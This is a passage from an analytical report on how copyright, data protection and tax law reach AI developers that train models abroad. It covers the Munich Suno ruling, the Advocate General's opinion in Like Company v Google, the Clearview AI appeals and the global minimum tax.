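The judges decided that all four fair use factors counted against Suno. The outputs closely resembled the songs, the songs were highly creative, Suno had copied complete recordings, and the outputs could replace the originals. The judges distinguished the Anthropic and Meta rulings because neither case involved infringing outputs. They also treated the circumvention of YouTube's protection as bad faith.

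The judges' reasoning on market harm is the weakest part of their analysis. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, and the judges thought the market effect would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a similar song. But that rate comes from prompts that contained the song's original lyrics and title, which most visitors had no reason to enter. The YouTube tutorials the judges also cited are better evidence, because they teach people to make covers of well-known songs with Suno.

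Under this approach, the court judges training abroad by the copyright law of the country where it happened, not by German copyright law. If Heron had paid for its recordings and trained in Singapore, it could rely on section 244 in Munich. If it had ripped them from YouTube, it would probably fail the lawful-access condition, and a German court could order it to stop training in Singapore. Outcomes are harder to predict under fair use, because judges in Munich and San Francisco could weigh the same four factors and reach different results.

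Suno could have avoided the finding that it made a copy in Germany by running its model only on American servers, though its replies would have been slower. Servers in Dublin or Amsterdam would be a poor alternative because the same EU directive governs copying there. The court also held that Suno communicated the songs to the German public by offering the service, even though the website ran from the United States. It rejected a narrower claim that Suno made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song cannot get it at a time of their choosing.

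The court set a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation and ordered Suno to disclose its revenue from the infringements. Suno could appeal when the judgment came out, and GEMA must provide €150,000 in security for each of the four prohibitions it wants to enforce before that prohibition becomes final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that compliance with the AI Act was no defence.

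### The first case in Luxembourg

Suno asked the Munich court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU copyright law binds national courts, but the judges considered a referral unnecessary. A court in Budapest referred questions in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The claim rests on a right, separate from copyright, that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their articles. Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini added a public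 controversy and a pool with specific dimensions, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he said that the exception does not allow developers to take works from obvious pirate sites or circumvent technical protection, and that owners can opt out, for example through robots.txt.

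The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also discusses whether EU law can protect authors against training outside the Union, but treats it as a hypothetical question. Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional, and the Court can decide the case without settling this one.

Google's answers to users are different. Gemini looks up web pages when someone asks a question and bases its reply on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar considers that the EU can regulate this without breaching territoriality. In his view, a publisher's reproduction right may cover an answer in two situations:

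- the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall;
- the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original.

Anyone may still repeat facts, and the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has begun deliberating but has not set a judgment date.

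### How much a model must memorise

EU copyright law sets no minimum length for a protected extract. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. In *Pelham* (2019), it held that a musician who alters a sample so that listeners cannot recognise it has not reproduced the recording. Together, these cases suggest that a model contains a copy of a work if someone can extract a recognisable, original part of the work from it. Open Future argues for a de minimis threshold, so that trivial fragments would not count as copies.

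Some lawyers deny that the weights contain a copy at all. As Pinsent Masons summarises their view, the model holds scattered information that forms a work only in response to a prompt. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court mistook an incidental effect of training for reproduction. The court's comparison with MP3 files partly answers this, because those also need a program to turn stored numbers into music. But an MP3 file plays the same song every time, whereas Suno needed as many as 176 attempts to reproduce one.

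A better way to decide is to ask where the information in the output came from. Choosing the best of 176 attempts adds about 7.5 bits, equivalent to seven or eight yes-or-no choices. A melody of 30 notes, each chosen freely from seven, takes about 84 bits. The true gap is smaller because real melodies are more predictable, the lyrics largely fix the rhythm, and a listener may recognise a tune from an imperfect version. Even so, luck might explain a match to a short, conventional phrase but is unlikely to explain a long, distinctive chorus. This could be checked by prompting the generator with lyrics from similar songs that were not in its training data. If it matched their melodies just as often, the matches would be poor evidence of memorisation.

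A model that memorises very little is much safer for Heron. Its weights are not copies of the works, so Heron can store them in Germany. Heron then risks infringing German copyright only through the occasional output that reproduces a work. The training remains subject to the law of the country where it took place.

The Munich judges left some doubt about this result. In the Suno judgment they wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Read literally, this would exclude almost every large model, because no developer can guarantee that its model has memorised nothing. That is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's view that the exception generally permits training. But the judges also wrote that "Not all models memorize their training data", and they based their orders on the six works GEMA had proved. The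 narrower reading, under which a developer is liable only for works its model has demonstrably memorised, seems more likely to survive an appeal.

Even then, a few songs can force a developer to alter, retrain or withdraw a model. The court ordered Suno to stop offering the affected model in Germany, and a developer cannot delete a song from the weights as it would delete a file. Famous works, which appear many times in the training data, are the most likely to create this problem.

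### Whether filtering the outputs helps

Heron could install a filter that checks each answer against a list of protected works and blocks close matches, which helps against claims about outputs. Under Szpunar's approach, credible and effective measures could relieve the provider of responsibility, unless infringing answers are inherent in its business model. A filter may also help under American law. In the Anthropic case, Anthropic had put filtering software between its model and its users, and the authors who sued did not allege that any infringing text had reached the public. The Munich judges relied on that absence of infringing outputs when they distinguished the case from Suno's.

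The filter does not remove copies of works from the model's weights. The Munich court treats storing a memorised work on a German server as infringement even if no user receives it. Heron would have to use the filter and also keep its servers outside the Union, which would leave a German court little conduct in Germany on which to base liability. If it published the weights instead, users could run the model without the filter, and every download in Germany would create another copy of the memorised works.

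A filter also makes memorisation harder to prove. GEMA won both cases with outputs from the public services, and a good filter would have blocked those outputs. German procedure has no equivalent of American pre-trial discovery, as SKW Schwarz notes, so a claimant may find it hard to test the unfiltered model.

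## Data protection: Clearview AI and personal data processed abroad

Heron can choose which country's copyright law governs its training by choosing where to make the copies. Training abroad often doesn't avoid the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing it includes collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. If an organisation has an establishment in the EU, such as a head office or a branch, the GDPR covers any processing of personal data connected with that establishment's work, wherever the processing happens. If Heron has its head office in Germany and trains on web pages that name people, the GDPR covers the training run even if the chips are in Texas.

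The GDPR also has two rules for data that companies handle outside Europe. One covers foreign companies that deal with people in the Union, and the other covers sending data out of the Union.

### Foreign companies and data transfers

Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers a company with no establishment in the Union if it processes data about people in the Union in connection with offering them goods or services, including free ones, or with monitoring their behaviour that takes place in the Union. The rule depends on where the people are, so their nationality and the location of the servers don't matter. Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and the UK GDPR has a matching rule for people in Britain.

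A developer in Texas that trains a chatbot to sell it in France fits the first situation fairly well, because the training relates to the offer. The case is less clear if the developer trains with no plans for Europe and launches there a year later, because there was no European offer for the training to relate to when it took place.

The transfer rules apply when an organisation covered by the GDPR sends personal data to a recipient outside the Union. The European Commission can decide that a country's law protects the data well enough. Otherwise the sender usually relies on the Commission's standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

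Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to its American parent, from which intelligence agencies could demand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the complaint in July 2020, in *Schrems II*. It struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending data to the United States, because American surveillance programmes went further than necessary and Europeans had no effective remedy against them. The court upheld the standard contractual clauses that companies also use to send data abroad, but a sender must check that the recipient can comply with them under local law, and must stop sending data if it can't.

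The judgment took effect through Facebook's Irish company, which was subject to European regulators, and placed no duties on American intelligence agencies. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined that company, by then part of Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing the transfers, and Meta challenged the decision in court. The transfer rules would restrict Heron's transfers of its German customers' chat logs to a separate company's data centre in country B.

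The rules on transferring personal data abroad do much less about scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that someone who puts personal data on a web page does not transfer it to every country where people can read it. When a scraper in Delaware copies the page, no European organisation has sent it the data. Regulators therefore have to rely on Article 3(2) of the GDPR.

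### How Clearview's face search works

Clearview AI, a US company incorporated in Delaware, is the leading test case for that article. It sells police forces and security agencies a face search engine built from photographs on the open internet. The UK Upper Tribunal's appeal judgment in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) describes the system in detail.

Clearview's crawlers visit public websites and copy pictures, along with their web addresses, any captions and the names of any linked social media profiles. Software discards pictures without a face. A machine-learning algorithm then turns each face into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar faces have similar numbers. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the system calculates its vector and returns up to 120 close matches with links to the pages they came from. In October 2022 the database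 held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day.

Clearview did this without a company or office in Britain. A small number of British clients tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and ran 721 searches. By the time the British regulator acted in 2022, Clearview's customers were in the United States and other countries, including Panama, Brazil and Mexico. But its database still contained photographs of people in Britain, so a search for a suspect in Panama compared the suspect's face with theirs.

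### The fines and the British appeal

Five European regulators have fined Clearview, mainly for processing people's faces without a legal basis and without telling them:

| Country | Year | Fine | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million in 2023, for not showing that it had complied |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) | |
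| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

The fines add up to just under €100 million, excluding the further penalties. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The British fine is not yet due because Clearview's appeal is still pending. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch fine unenforceable and said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU.

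In Britain, Clearview argued that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had no power over it. The First-tier Tribunal agreed in October 2023, although it rejected much of Clearview's reasoning. It found that Clearview's processing related to the monitoring of people in Britain. But foreign police and security agencies did the monitoring, and the tribunal held that this work fell outside the GDPR, which excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law". The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025.

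Clearview argued that Article 3(2) covers only the organisation that does the monitoring, and that it neither controls nor knows what its clients do with their search results. The Upper Tribunal held that the words "related to" also cover a company whose processing serves someone else's monitoring. The First-tier Tribunal had already pointed out that, on Clearview's reading, a company could avoid the law by giving the data processing to one legal entity and the monitoring to another. An AI developer could try something similar by moving its training to a foreign subsidiary.

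According to Clifford Chance (2025), Clearview argued that collecting and indexing large amounts of data is not monitoring without some further analysis or use. The First-tier Tribunal had partly accepted this. It thought that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so a person's height is not behaviour but smoking or driving a car is. On that view, a police officer who studies the search results is monitoring someone, but the software that sorts faces by the numbers that represent them is not. The Upper Tribunal took the broader view that automated collection, sorting and storage can count as monitoring if the data may later be used to profile people, even if no human is watching and another organisation does the profiling.

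The broader definition probably still excludes ordinary language model training. The developer collects a great deal of text about named people, but does so to teach the model to predict text, not to build a picture of each person. Regulators would have a better argument that the training relates to a service offered in Europe.

**Foreign state clients.** The Upper Tribunal held that the exclusion concerns powers that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. It compared the EU to a members' club, whose rules would hardly deal with non-members. International law protects foreign states and private companies acting as their agents, but Clearview sold its service commercially and denied being anyone's agent. Its lawyers called its processing and its clients' "two sides of the same coin". The judges replied that these were separate tasks, as in any exchange of data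 between two parties, because the client uploads a picture and Clearview then searches for it.

Clearview also relied on a presumption that Parliament does not intend to regulate foreigners abroad, partly because doing so would be futile. The judges rejected this argument because the GDPR expressly covers conduct abroad. Their reading of the law is sound, but it leaves open how Britain would collect the fine.

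The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and has not yet given judgment. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the grounds of appeal, based on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and says that its services to foreign states are exempt in any case.

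If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, the appeal fails, because Clearview claims no exemption for its own monitoring. The argument about foreign states matters only if the clients alone do the monitoring and Clearview's processing relates to that monitoring. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to consider whether Clearview broke the rules and whether the fine the ICO imposed in May 2022 was justified.

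*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court an order to delete data could end its business. One reason may be that the British faces are hard to find. After a legal settlement in Illinois in May 2022, Clearview blocked searches of pictures with Illinois coordinates, and stopped making vectors from pictures on servers with Illinois internet addresses or on sites with words such as "Chicago" in the address. A similar block for Britain would miss many people. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location coordinates, and a Londoner's portrait on an American website may have no visible link to Britain.

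### Deploying a model after unlawful training

Clearview keeps the photographs it collects, so a regulator knows what to order it to delete. A trained model stores weights instead, and it may be impossible to find a particular person's data in them. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, what should happen to a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

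Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if, considering all the means someone might reasonably use, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set or that ordinary queries would produce it. A model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice can never count as anonymous. Most models need a case-by-case assessment, in which the regulator examines the developer's documentation and how well the model resists attempts to extract data. Information can remain in the weights without a readable record, as with the song lyrics in the Munich case.

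The opinion then works through three scenarios.

In the first, the developer trains unlawfully, personal data remains in the model, and the same developer deploys it. The EDPB does not say that the deployment is automatically unlawful, but the unlawful training counts against a developer that relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. A regulator can also act on the training itself by fining the developer, ordering it to erase part or all of the dataset or, if that is proportionate, ordering it to erase the model.

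In the second scenario, a different company deploys the model. Suppose a bank in Milan downloads Heron's weights, which retain personal data. The bank is responsible for its own processing, so it must make an appropriate check that Heron did not develop the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from, for instance whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The higher the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the check must be. This matters for offshore training because a regulator can enforce the duty against a company in Europe even if it cannot reach the developer.

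However, if the GDPR never applied to the training, because the developer was abroad and had no connection with Europe at the time, the bank may have no infringement to discover. The bank would still need its own legal basis for using a model that contains personal data.

In the third scenario the developer trains unlawfully but anonymises the model before anyone deploys it. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even though the training was unlawful. The GDPR still covers any new personal data the deploying company collects, such as users' questions. A developer's word is not enough to show that a model is anonymous, and the EDPB (2025) says in its slides that "the bar is high".

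The third scenario is the most favourable to a developer that ignored the rules abroad. The EDPB's position makes sense for the people in the training data, since the finished model no longer reveals anything about them, but it is weaker as a deterrent. Regulators keep their powers over the training itself. However, a fine or an erasure order means little to a developer they can't reach, and its European customers could go on using the model.

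### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular worldwide within days. On 28 January the Italian regulator, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, from which sources and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it in China, according to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025). The Garante also asked about the data used to train the system.

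DeepSeek replied that the GDPR did not apply to it. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies said that they had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed their app from the Italian app stores. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked, with some limits on new registrations. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect.

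Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* explains that the Garante considered DeepSeek to be offering a service to people in Italy, which brought it under Article 3(2). According to the GDPR's preamble, a website merely being accessible in Italy would not be enough, but the app's earlier presence in Italian stores is stronger evidence. DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy that it stored their data in China, and it had not appointed a representative in the Union. The GDPR requires most foreign companies covered by Article 3(2) to appoint one, and the AI Act has a similar rule for foreign developers. According to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, the Garante issued the order because DeepSeek's data practices were opaque.

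The Garante's order concerned the data of people using DeepSeek's chatbot in Italy, and the regulator could establish what happened to that data in two days from the website and the privacy policy. It did not have to establish where DeepSeek had trained its models, what was in the training data or whether the GDPR covered the training. That could have taken years, and DeepSeek had little reason to help. Because it covered only users' data, the order did nothing for Italians who never used the chatbot but whose data may have been in the training set.

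### Fines and access to the market

Italy had used the same approach in 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. OpenAI blocked Italian users, gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training, and reopened the service about four weeks later. The ban worked because OpenAI wanted Italian customers, and a company that wants them also has reason to accept smaller demands. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly for being late to appoint its EU representative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

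Clearview has no European customers to lose, partly because of regulators' actions. Sweden's regulator, for instance, fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service. But Clearview can still copy European photographs and sell searches in America. Courts in the United States generally do not enforce other countries' fines, and a company without European offices or bank accounts has nothing there for a regulator to seize. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an organisation founded by Schrems, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Both approaches could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, but neither has yet changed what Clearview does.

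Legal pressure in the United States has had more effect, as the block on Illinois pictures shows. In a separate class action, Clearview agreed to give the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, but a federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges thought the benefits "meager" and were concerned that nobody had agreed to them on behalf of the nationwide class. The claimants may end up with more or with nothing, but an American court, unlike a European regulator, can decide who owns shares in a Delaware company.

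Blocking a developer from a market also works less well when the developer publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does. The Garante's order covered DeepSeek's own service, but anyone in Italy could still download the models and run them on their own computers without sending any data to China. If a business does this, the Garante can ask what it did to check how DeepSeek trained the model, though the business may be unable to find out.

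## Tax: profits moved abroad and the global minimum tax

Governments dealt with companies moving valuable assets abroad to avoid tax long before AI. Profit shifting means arranging a group of companies so that its profits appear in a low-tax country instead of the countries where its staff and customers are. A group can do this through contracts between its own companies, without moving any people or machines.

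### How a group shifts its profits

Companies usually move profits abroad using intangible property, such as patents, trade marks, software or the weights of a model. Suppose Heron earns a profit of 100 in its home country A, which taxes profits at 25%. Heron sets up a subsidiary in country D, which taxes them at 5%, and transfers the rights in its model to that subsidiary. The company in A keeps selling the model but now pays the subsidiary a royalty, which it deducts from its taxable profit as a business expense. If royalties come to 80, A can tax only the remaining 20.

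| Arrangement | Tax on profit left in A | Tax on the shifted 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shifting | 25 | None | 25 |
| 80 shifted to D | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 80 shifted, with a top-up to 15% | 5 | 12 | 17 |

Shifting the profit saves Heron 16 in tax. A top-up tax that raises the rate on that profit to 15% cuts the saving to 8, ignoring exemptions. Some saving remains because A's rate is higher than 15%.

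American companies move profits to Ireland on a large scale. *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland* (Setser and Weilandt, 2026) estimates that foreign multinationals booked just under $300 billion in profit there last year. Microsoft booked over 80% of its $62.5 billion international profit in Ireland in its 2026 financial year, and paid more tax to the Irish government ($6.5 billion) than to the US Treasury ($6.25 billion). Microsoft has thousands of employees in Ireland, so some of that profit comes from real work there, but that work hardly accounts for 80% of its international profit. Ireland also lets companies deduct the cost of intellectual property they buy from their own group, which can reduce their tax further.

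### Pricing and control

Tax authorities first tried to control the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Under the arm's-length principle, Heron's subsidiary must pay what an independent buyer would have paid for the rights. The OECD (2022) describes this principle as the international consensus on valuing cross-border deals within a group.

This works for steel or office rent, where independent companies make similar deals. It works badly for a unique asset, and the group knows more about the asset than the tax office does. Heron could transfer the rights at a low price a month before training ends, when nobody can be sure whether the model will earn ten million or ten billion. The OECD's guidelines now let tax authorities treat the asset's later earnings as evidence of what the price should have been.

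A second answer is to assign profit according to who does the work. The OECD's *Aligning Transfer Pricing Outcomes with Value Creation, Actions 8-10* (2015) revised the guidelines for cases where a contract gives profits to a company that doesn't do the corresponding work. Legal rights and contracts are still the starting point, as TPGuidelines' *Legal rights* explains, but legal ownership alone no longer entitles a subsidiary to the income (Tax Notes International (2018)). The tax authority looks at five functions, known as DEMPE: development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation. For each one, it establishes which company performs it, which controls the risks and which supplies the assets, and allocates profit accordingly. If the subsidiary in D provided the money but employs nobody who could judge the research, it earns at most a return on that money, and the rest of the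 80 goes back to A.

Under DEMPE, where a model is trained matters little. If Heron's researchers in A choose the data, design the model and decide when to stop, the company that rents out chips in B has provided a routine service and earns a modest margin. Copyright law is nearly the reverse, because Getty's claim over the training depended on where the machines made the copies, and showing that people in London had directed the work would not have helped.

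Groups can respond to DEMPE by moving some staff to the foreign subsidiary. A subsidiary with a few dozen senior staff who actually control the research has a much better claim to the profits than one with no staff. Setser and Weilandt note that most firms now want to book their profits in countries that comply with the OECD's standards, which favours Ireland over a pure tax haven.

### Apple in Ireland

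The best-known dispute involved two companies registered in Ireland, Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe. They held the rights to use Apple's intellectual property outside North and South America, and neither was resident for tax in Ireland or anywhere else. In rulings in 1991 and 2007, the Irish tax authority accepted a method that allocated a small share of the companies' profits to their Irish branches and the rest to their "head offices", which had no employees or premises. In 2011, Apple Sales International made a profit of about €16 billion, of which around €50 million was taxable in Ireland.

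In 2016 the European Commission decided that the rulings were unlawful state aid, meaning an advantage that a government gives to particular companies. It ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion for the years 2003 to 2014, plus interest. Ireland and Apple challenged the decision and won in the EU's General Court in 2020. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment in September 2024 and upheld the Commission's decision.

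The Commission reasoned that the branches must have earned the income from the rights, because the head offices had nobody who could manage those rights. Apple replied that engineers and executives in California had created the value. The Court of Justice held that Irish tax law required comparing each company's branch with its own head office, so the work of the American parent, a separate company, did not count. A DEMPE analysis of the whole group would probably have assigned much of the profit to California, but American law at the time let companies postpone tax on most of their subsidiaries' foreign profits until they brought the money home.

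The Commission could enforce its order because the order was addressed to Ireland, an EU member state that had already collected the money from Apple and put it in a holding account. European regulators have no comparable leverage over Clearview.

### Taxing the parent and setting a floor

Other rules apply to the parent company. The United States has taxed some income of American-owned foreign subsidiaries since 1962, and many countries have similar rules for controlled foreign companies. A group can respond with an inversion, which moves its parent abroad, usually through a merger with a foreign company. Controlled foreign company rules are weaker within the EU, because in *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006) the Court of Justice allowed member states to apply them to subsidiaries in other member states only when the arrangement is wholly artificial.

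The global minimum tax adds to these rules a floor that many countries share. More than 135 countries and territories joined the plan in October 2021, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*. It covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million. For each country where a group operates, the tax authorities compare its effective rate there with 15%, and if the rate is lower, a top-up makes up the difference. Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) describes three rules for collecting it:

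1. The country where the profit arose can charge the top-up itself, through a domestic minimum tax.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's country charges the parent.
3. If neither does, the other countries where the group operates can collect the money, under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule.

Heron therefore pays the extra 8 whatever D does, and D only decides whether it or another government gets the money. This gives low-tax countries a strong reason to adopt the tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. Ireland expects €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Regfollower reports that by May 2026, 50 jurisdictions had qualified for the domestic tax and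 44 for the parent-company rule. No country has to adopt the rules, but the plan's members have agreed to accept them when other members apply them.

**Exemptions.** The top-up exempts profit equal to a percentage of a group's payroll and physical assets in each country. That percentage will fall in stages to 5%. If Heron's subsidiary in D owned chips and buildings worth 200, then at 5% the exemption would cover 10 of the 80 in profit. The top-up would drop from 8 to 7, and Heron's total tax to 16. Michel (2026), writing for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, observes in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that the tax therefore falls mostly on profits from intangibles.

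Since January 2026, countries have also been able to offer certain tax breaks for spending or production without triggering a top-up. The usual limit is 5.5% of the group's payroll or depreciation in the country, whichever is greater. Chips lose value quickly, which raises the limit for data centres. A company that writes off €1 billion of chips over five years has €200 million of depreciation a year and could receive up to €11 million a year in these tax breaks. Governments can therefore still use tax to compete for data centres, within limits.

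### The 2026 arrangement for American groups

The United States objected to other countries collecting top-ups from American groups, which already pay an American tax on their foreign subsidiaries' income. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) sets out the compromise that the participating countries reached in January, known as the side-by-side system. It exempts a group from the parent-company rule and the backstop if its ultimate parent is in a country with an approved tax regime. That country must have, among other things:

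- a corporate tax rate of at least 20%;
- a minimum tax of at least 15% on a broad measure of domestic profit;
- a broad tax on foreign income, including income that subsidiaries have not paid out;
- no material risk that its groups' effective rate falls below 15%, either at home or on their foreign operations taken together.

The United States is the only country with an approved regime so far, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. American groups still pay the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they operate. For 2025, Amgen, GE Aerospace and Mastercard were among the groups that paid extra tax to reach 15% in some countries, and the exemption doesn't apply to earlier years (Bloomberg Tax's *US Firms Likely to See Relief From Global Minimum Tax Dilemma* (2026)).

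The global minimum tax applies country by country, while the American tax pools a group's foreign income. Suppose Heron were American and D had no domestic top-up tax. The American tax on foreign income is 12.6% before credits, or about 10.1 on the 80 of profit shifted to D. Heron could subtract 90% of the 4 it had paid in D, leaving about 6.5. Including the tax in D, Heron would pay about 10.5 on the shifted profit, while a German group would pay 12. If Heron also paid high taxes in other countries, it could use spare credits from there to reduce the 6.5, perhaps to nothing. If D did have a domestic top-up tax, both groups would pay 12.

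Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that a group whose ultimate parent is outside the United States doesn't qualify for the exemption, and both rules cover all its operations, even if an intermediate company is American. This could encourage groups to move their parent companies to the United States. The participating countries have promised to review by 2029 whether groups are making such moves and whether profits are growing in low-tax countries that have no domestic top-up tax.

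### What has happened to profit shifting

Nobody has yet measured how much the minimum tax has reduced profit shifting. Using a model that takes the American exemption into account, the OECD estimates a fall of between 22.6% and 44.6%, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). In January 2024, before the exemption existed, the OECD forecast a fall of about half (EY's *OECD releases updated estimates of the economic impact*).

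The best observed evidence comes from an OECD working paper, *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*. It compares how groups just above the €750 million threshold and similar groups just below it, which don't owe the tax, changed between 2022–2023 and 2024, the first year of the rules. EY reports that the effective tax rate of covered groups rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. The paper found no significant fall in investment or employment. From the rise in tax rates, it estimates that governments collected an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024. Thomas, writing for Reuters, reports that this was 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

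A higher tax rate doesn't show that profits have moved back. In Heron's case, the top-up raises the tax from 9 to 17 while the whole 80 stays in D. The paper also uses each group's overall accounting rate, which, as Taxand points out, can't separate the effects of the three collection rules. Comparing groups near the threshold gives little evidence about groups hundreds of times larger, which do much of the shifting. The data also predate the American exemption.

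Michel calls the tax a disappointment because the first year's revenue was about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. Using published research on how companies respond to tax, he also estimates that investment will later fall by about 8%. A single year's data can't show whether he is right, because companies commit to large investments years ahead. He also points out that tax rates rose most among groups whose home country applied the parent-company rule, and concludes that countries could have achieved much of the increase alone. However, a country acting alone would have had more reason to fear that its companies would leave.

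**Taxes on sales.** All of these rules require governments to decide where a profit arose, but a tax on sales to local customers does not. Since 2020, Britain has charged 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company can't avoid the tax by moving its patents or headquarters. A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins, so Britain lets them use an alternative calculation, under which they owe nothing if they make a loss on the taxed services. The United States considers such taxes unfair to its companies, and Canada dropped its own in 2025 under the threat of losing trade talks. A broader plan to give the customers' countries a share of the largest groups' profits has stalled, and governments have asked the OECD how to continue (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital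 Economy*).

### Could a floor work for training?

Heron can move its weights as easily as a patent, since it can assign the rights by contract and copy the file in half an hour. A patent has no physical location, so tax law has to decide where its income belongs, but a training run happens in a building with thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity. An island with no large data centre can house a patent-holding company but not a frontier training run, so fewer countries could serve as havens for training than for patents.

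A top-up also needs a shortfall that someone can measure and make up later. A tax rate of 5% is ten points short of 15%, and any government can collect the difference. Copyright rules come closest to meeting this condition. If B requires no licences, A could charge Heron for the ones it would have needed at home before letting it sell the model. Safety rules fit less well. A regulator in A can repeat a safety test on the finished model, but it can't protect the weights from theft during a training run that has already ended.

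Low-tax countries adopted the minimum tax because another government would otherwise have taken the money. The money Heron spent on meeting stricter training rules would go to authors, auditors and engineers rather than to another government, so B's treasury would lose nothing by staying lenient. B might still raise its standards if large markets accepted its approval in place of their own checks, since that would save developers time.

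No international body sets an agreed minimum standard for training AI models. Agreeing on a minimum tax was easier in one respect, because large companies already kept audited accounts that measured their profits. Even so, countries took from 2013, when the OECD published its plan against profit shifting, until 2021 to agree on a minimum rate, and they have issued guidance on the details nearly every year since. Multinational groups now file a standard return that tax authorities exchange, but AI developers file no common international return on where and how they trained a model.

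A minimum standard for AI training would also need American support, because many of the largest developers are American. The United States could ask other countries to accept its rules as equivalent, as it did with the global minimum tax, and some American states already have AI laws that apply to developers wherever they train. But the tax exemption depends on numerical tests, such as the 20% rate, that other governments can check. For training, governments would first have to agree on what to measure.

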